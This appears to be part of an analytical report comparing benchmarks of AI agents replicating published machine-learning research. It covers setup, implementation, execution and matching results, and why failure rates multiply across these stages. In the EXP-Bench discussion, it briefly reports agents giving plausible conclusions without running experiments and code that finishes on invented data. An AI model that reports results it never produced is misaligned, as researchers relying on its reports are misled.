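The authors' code is a weaker standard than it may seem. Researchers usually write code to demonstrate an idea, and may stop optimizing it once it supports the paper's claims. They had no fixed score to beat or automatic judge. Newer models may also know of related techniques published after the paper. Nobody recorded how long the authors took, so the benchmark does not measure how an agent compares with a researcher given the same five hours.

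Mang and colleagues rate the median task as about as difficult as the strongest agent can handle. They calculate difficulty from the agents' own results, so this rating means that the strongest agent would pass a median task about half the time. Faisal concludes from the rating that agents already work at the level of researchers on this kind of task, but the scale doesn't rate human researchers, so it can't show whether agents have reached that level. The 28 passes show that Opus 5.5 can often improve on published research code when the surrounding system already works and the agent can measure its progress.

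## Which parts of replication improved fastest

Agents improved fastest at rerunning code that was already known to work. Scores for writing code from a paper rose almost as quickly, but scores for the whole task, in which the new code must also run and reproduce the published results, rose slowly. Evaluators used different models and judges for the last two sets of scores, so the difference in how fast they rose is less certain than it looks.

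Replication has four parts: setting up the software, implementing the method, running the experiments and matching the reported results. Most published scores combine several of these. The best scores for individual parts date from 2025, so they show which parts were weak then, but not how quickly each has improved since.

### PaperBench's scores by type of requirement

In an appendix, Starace and colleagues give separate scores for PaperBench's three types of requirement. Each score is the weighted share of requirements of that type that the agent met, averaged over papers.

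| Agent | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BasicAgent | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
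| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| PhDs, best of three (three papers) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Every agent did far better on code than on anything else, but better code did not reliably lead to more successful experiments. With BasicAgent, Claude scored almost twice as high as o1 on code but only a third as high on execution. IterativeAgent improved o1's score only on code.

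Tripling o1's time to 36 hours did not improve its code. Its execution score rose by 2.9 points, which could be chance, and its results score rose from zero to 1.4%. o1 seems to have spent the extra day running experiments.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the code requirements' weight in the total score. GPT-4o earned almost no credit for execution or results, so nearly all of its 4.1% total came from its 7.7% on code, which implies a weight of about 53% (4.1 / 7.7). The same calculation for o1 with IterativeAgent gives 56%, which is slightly too high because o1 also earned some execution credit. On this estimate, an agent that wrote perfect code but never ran it would get a total score of about 55%.

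Chen and colleagues published no such breakdown for the full runs of 2026, but the estimated weight limits the possible breakdowns of their best score, 33.7% for GLM-5 with AiScientist. If the agent earned nothing for execution and results, its code score must have been about 61%. If its code was only as good as o1's, code contributed about 24 points and execution and results contributed the other 10, more than a fifth of the points available for them. The total therefore doesn't show whether agents got better at running experiments or only at writing code.

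### Five benchmarks that test parts of the work

Several research groups released benchmarks in spring 2025 that test only part of a replication. *EnvBench* (2025) tests setup. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) test implementation by removing functions from a paper's code and asking a model to rewrite them. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoExperiment, in which the agent must also run the experiment afterward. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers whole experiments and scores each phase.

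| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench | March 2025 | 329 Python repositories | 6.7% |
| EnvBench | March 2025 | 665 repositories in Java and related languages | 29.5% |
| SciReplicate-Bench | April 2025 | 100 functions from 36 papers | 39% |
| EXP-Bench | May 2025 | 461 experiments from 51 papers | 0.5% fully correct |
| AutoExperiment | June 2025 | 85 functions from 4 papers | 36.5% with one function removed |
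| LMR-Bench | June 2025 | 28 functions or groups of functions from 23 papers | 42.9% |

The benchmarks define success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For example, a SciReplicate-Bench task counts as solved if one function passes its tests, while an EXP-Bench task requires a correct design, implementation and conclusion. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

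### Setup

EnvBench shows how hard installation was for agents in early 2025. The best of three methods, two of which were agents, correctly configured 22 of 329 Python repositories. The success rate for Java and related languages was over four times as high, but most machine learning code is in Python. The installation scripts often contained errors. The repositories are general software, so the exact rate may not apply to research code.

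By 2026, setup was no longer the main obstacle in the two benchmarks that recorded causes of failure. In the CORE-Bench reruns by Nadgir and colleagues, only 6 of 56 failures came directly from dependencies. In RECLAIM, 24 of 400 runs failed because the agent could not install or build software. These figures can't be compared directly with EnvBench's, because the CORE-Bench papers' code was known to run and RECLAIM includes some papers with no code to install. Still, an agent that failed to install nine out of ten Python projects could hardly have done so well on CORE-Bench. Setup has probably improved a great deal, although there is no series of scores over time for setup alone.

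### Implementation

SciReplicate-Bench tests whether a model can turn a paper's description of an algorithm into a working function. The papers come from 2024 language-processing conferences. The model receives the LaTeX source of the description, the function's inputs and outputs, the full paper with its references, and the surrounding code. A solution must give the right output on all ten test cases.

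Xiang and colleagues split the work between two agents. One searches the paper and its references for missing details, and the other searches the repository, looks things up online and tests the code. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model, the results were:

| Tools available | Functions that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Paper search | 5% |
| Code search and testing | 32% |
| Both | 39% |

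Nearly all the improvement came from access to the code. A function in a research repository usually calls other functions there, and a model that can't see them has to guess their names and behavior.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models understood the algorithms but had trouble implementing them. They base this on a second score. The model labels each step of its code with a comment, and GPT-4o matches the comments to the steps of a reference solution. Matched steps and matched links between steps earn credit according to their importance. Without any tools, the models averaged 0.73 on this score. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the model is given the algorithm's description and can restate it in the comments.

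LMR-Bench covers similar tasks from five years of papers on language models. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each solved 12 of 28 tasks when given the paper and relevant code in a prompt. In OpenHands, where the model had to find everything itself, o4-mini solved 10 and GPT-4.1 solved 9. Yan and colleagues attribute 43% of the agents' errors to an incomplete understanding of the problem, such as leaving out a stopping rule that the paper only implies. They attribute 28% to fragile code and 14% to failing to find something defined in another file.

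AutoExperiment installs the software in advance and gives the agent the command to run. The agent has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report numbers within 5% of those from the original code. Kim and colleagues shortened some of the experiments and limited each attempt to 30 minutes.

Agents hardly needed the paper when only one function was missing. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, because it could often infer what a function should do from the rest of the code. The paper mattered more as Kim and colleagues removed more functions, and GPT-4o solved none of the tasks without it once four were missing. High scores for filling in one function are therefore weak evidence that an agent can work from a paper alone.

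The rise in code-only PaperBench scores suggests that implementation has improved greatly since then. The PaperBench agents started with an empty repository. A newer agent would presumably also do much better on the 2025 function-writing tasks, but this is an inference from a different benchmark.

### Running experiments and drawing conclusions

EXP-Bench gives the agent a research question, a short description of the method and the authors' repository with key scripts removed. The agent never sees the paper. It has 40 minutes and four GPUs to design an experiment, write the missing code, run it and answer the question. A judge based on o3-mini grades the design, implementation and conclusion, and a separate program runs the code in a clean environment.

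The table shows four models in OpenHands. The scores for design, implementation and conclusion are the average share of requirements met.

| Model | Design | Implementation | Conclusion | Code ran | Code correct and ran | All correct and ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 15.0% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 13.4% | 33.2% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
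| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 26.2% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.2% | 19.5% | 15.7% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Kon and colleagues ran the code for only some of the tasks, so the last column covers two tasks for o3-mini and one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Code that ran was often incorrect. Claude's code ran on a third of the tasks checked but was both correct and working on only 15%. Nova Pro's code ran on 27% and was never fully correct. An experiment can finish without errors even if it uses invented data or leaves out the method it was meant to test.

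Conclusions were an even less reliable sign of success. o3-mini met 21% of the requirements for conclusions but produced correct, working code on 3% of the tasks. Kon and colleagues found that agents in OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running the experiment.

The most common implementation problem was a missing component (39.7%), such as a training technique the method depended on. The most common execution problem was a misconfigured environment or missing dependency (29.4%), followed by errors in scripts and files (23.8%). So setup was still a serious problem in May 2025, even when the agent started with the paper's repository.

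Reinforcement learning is an exception to the usual pattern of scores by field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met 48% of the implementation requirements in that field, more than its overall average, but its code ran slightly less often than average. DeepCode also wrote good code for PaperBench's reinforcement learning papers, while agents in the full runs of 2026 scored very low on them. These results suggest that running the experiments is harder for agents than writing the algorithms.

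### How modest failure rates multiply

A complete replication requires every part to work. Suppose an agent succeeds at setup 90% of the time, at implementation 80%, at running the experiments 80% and at matching the result 70%, each time given that the earlier parts worked. Its rate of complete success is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.40$$

It fails more often than it succeeds, although no single part fails more than 30% of the time.

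RECLAIM's results give a real example. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate fell from 41% to 27% without weights and to 12% without code. If the groups of papers differed only in the work left to the agent, having to train the model would multiply the success rate by 0.66, and having to write the code would multiply it by another 0.44. These factors are only illustrative, because the groups contain different papers and the first drop could be chance.

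AutoExperiment allows a more direct test. If success on each missing function were independent, the pass rate with two functions missing would be the square of the rate with one missing.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing, if independent | Two missing, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
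| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

All four models did slightly worse than simple multiplication predicts. Most of these differences could be noise, since there were only 94 two-function tasks, but they are also to be expected because a task with two missing functions has more experiments to get right, 8.7 on average instead of 6.1. With five missing functions, most models solved almost no tasks.

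EXP-Bench has the same pattern across phases. On the tasks whose code Kon and colleagues ran, the average score was 20.6% when the agent only had to avoid cheating. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run.

Multiplication can also hide progress for a long time. Imagine a published result that depends on ten independent code requirements:

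| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 43% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 93% | 48% |

If requirements were independent, an agent whose code score rose from 43% to 80% would still miss most results, but a further rise to 93% would more than quadruple its success rate. In practice, one misunderstanding can break several requirements at once, and some errors hardly affect the result. Even so, result scores should stay low until code scores are high and then rise quickly. If that is right, the models with code-only scores above 90% may be much better at matching results than any model with a published full-run score.

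### Rates of improvement

The table compares the main series. Its last column gives the share of the gap between the first score and 100% that agents had closed by the end.

| Series | Start | End | Months | Gain in points | Distance to 100% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning code, CORE-Bench Hard | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 | 15 | 74 | 94% |
| Rerunning code, SUPER | 16.3%, September 2024 | 41.1%, October 2025 | 13 | 25 | 30% |
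| Code-only PaperBench | 43.4%, April 2025 | 93.0%, August 2026 | 16 | 50 | 88% |
| Full PaperBench runs of up to 24 hours | 24.4%, April 2025 | 33.7%, April 2026 | 12 | 9 | 12% |

Progress on CORE-Bench was rapid even without the corrections to the grading. The last score would then be 77.8%, a gain of 56 points. CORE-Bench also gives no partial credit, so its scores are harder to raise than PaperBench's. But its papers are mostly outside machine learning, and their code was known to run. On SUPER, which uses less tidy machine learning code, agents improved about a third as much in a similar time, although those results don't include Claude Code or Codex.

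Code-only scores on PaperBench rose faster than full-run scores. A difference in papers can't explain this, because both series use the same 20. The change of judge can't easily explain it either. Code-only scores, all judged by o3-mini, rose by 30 points in the eight months to December 2025. For full-run scores to have risen as much under o3-mini, GPT-5.4 must have scored the same work more than a third lower than o3-mini would have.

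The choice of models is a bigger problem. The highest code-only scores belong to the strongest models of August 2026, and nobody has published full-run scores for them. Gemini-3-Flash has both kinds of score, and they give no evidence that code improved faster. Its code-only score with ReproAgent was 39.7%, below o1's 43.4%, while its full-run score with AiScientist was 30.5%, above o1's 24.4%. The scaffolds differ, so this doesn't prove that full runs improved faster, but it means the gap between 50 and 9 points partly reflects which models people tested.

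Scaffolds also affect scores, but a worse scaffold at the end of the series does not explain the slow rise in full runs. With BasicAgent alone, the best full-run score rose from 21.0% to 22.6%, while the best score on code rose from 35.4% to 93.0%. If anything, including AiScientist made the progress look faster.

### Why code-only scores are so much higher

The best code-only score is 93%, while the full-run averages of GPT-5.5 and the two AiScientist agents are close to 30%. Much of this gap comes from the scoring. If code carries 55% of the weight, an agent that meets 93% of the code requirements and nothing else scores about 51% in a full run, so the weighting would account for about 42 of the 63 points.

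Starace and colleagues provide another way to estimate this. They fitted a line to o1's scores on the two versions of PaperBench:

$$\text{full score} = 0.45 \times \text{code-only score} + 0.05$$

A code-only score of 93% would then correspond to a full-run score of 47%. For Gemini-3-Flash, the line gives a full-run score of 23%. The model actually scored slightly less with the standard scaffolds (19% to 21%) and more with AiScientist (30.5%).

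The line is unreliable at 93%. It describes only o1, which averaged 43%, so 93% is far outside its usual range. Code-only scores also account for only 23% of the variation in o1's full-run scores (the correlation is 0.48). The line can't be right at the top either, since it gives 50% for perfect code, while a perfect replication scores 100%. o1 earned little credit for execution or results, however good its code was. An agent that wrote almost everything correctly should have more working experiments, so 47% may be too low for it. But in a full run, the agent also has to spend time running experiments, so its code could be worse.

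Weights alone can't explain the low scores of the 2026 full runs. GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%, so it met at most about 54% of the code requirements, even if all its credit came from code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% on code alone. The newer model is presumably better, but a 36-point improvement in code from one version to the next seems unlikely. A stricter judge in the full runs, or Codex stopping early, could account for some of the difference.

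A judge may grade code too leniently when nobody has run it, because reading code is a poor way to find errors. In AutoExperiment, 69.4% of the agents' first attempts crashed, and only 29.1% of runs recovered to a working state. But in a full run, the judge also grades code requirements by reading the code, so leniency would raise both the code-only score and the full score. It would raise the code-only score about twice as much, because code is only half of the full score.

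Some evidence also suggests that judges can be too strict. In five of six comparisons on LMR-Bench, a language model judged fewer solutions completely correct than passed the tests, and in the sixth the numbers were equal. For GPT-4.1, 43% of solutions passed the tests, but the judge rated only 7% completely correct. That judge compared each solution with the original code and tended to reject valid alternatives, whereas PaperBench's judge uses a rubric. Lenient judging may contribute to the gap, but nobody has shown that it does.

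The scripts that agents submitted in 2025 typically ran for only a few minutes, which is consistent with their low execution scores. A single execution requirement can cover every model, dataset and training setup in one of the paper's tables, so a script that tests only some of them earns nothing for that requirement. An agent could therefore implement a method correctly and still get little credit for running it. Chen and colleagues do not report how long the 2026 scripts ran, so it is unclear whether short experiments are still the main problem.

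Limited GPU time was not what stopped the agents tested so far. The scripts of 2025 used less than 1% of the evaluators' 12-hour limit, o1 gained little from an extra 24 hours, and RECLAIM's agents left most of their GPU budgets unused. The limit could eventually hold back a very good agent, because some experiments may not fit on one GPU within 12 hours.

Failing to check results against the paper was the most common mistake in RECLAIM, and the higher-scoring AiScientist attempts spent more of their steps on checking. These are correlations, and checking may not have caused the higher scores, because an agent whose code works has more to check.

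Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that feedback helps. In AutoExperiment, GPT-4o passed 8.3% of the tasks when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and 35.3% when it could run the code, read the errors and decide what to do next. For o3-mini, the rates were 27.8% and 33.3%. But fixing crashes is easier than noticing that a finished experiment gave the wrong number. When GPT-4o made five attempts at each task, at least one was correct for 48.2% of tasks, but it achieved only part of that gain when it had to pick the best attempt itself.

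Short experiments and missing checks best explain the low execution and result scores. They often occur together, because an agent that stops once its code runs has no full-scale result to compare with the paper. However, they don't explain why GPT-5.5's code score must have been so low. Separating the effects of the model, the judge and the task would require giving one of the models that scored above 90% a full run, using the same judge for both versions, and publishing the scores by type of requirement.
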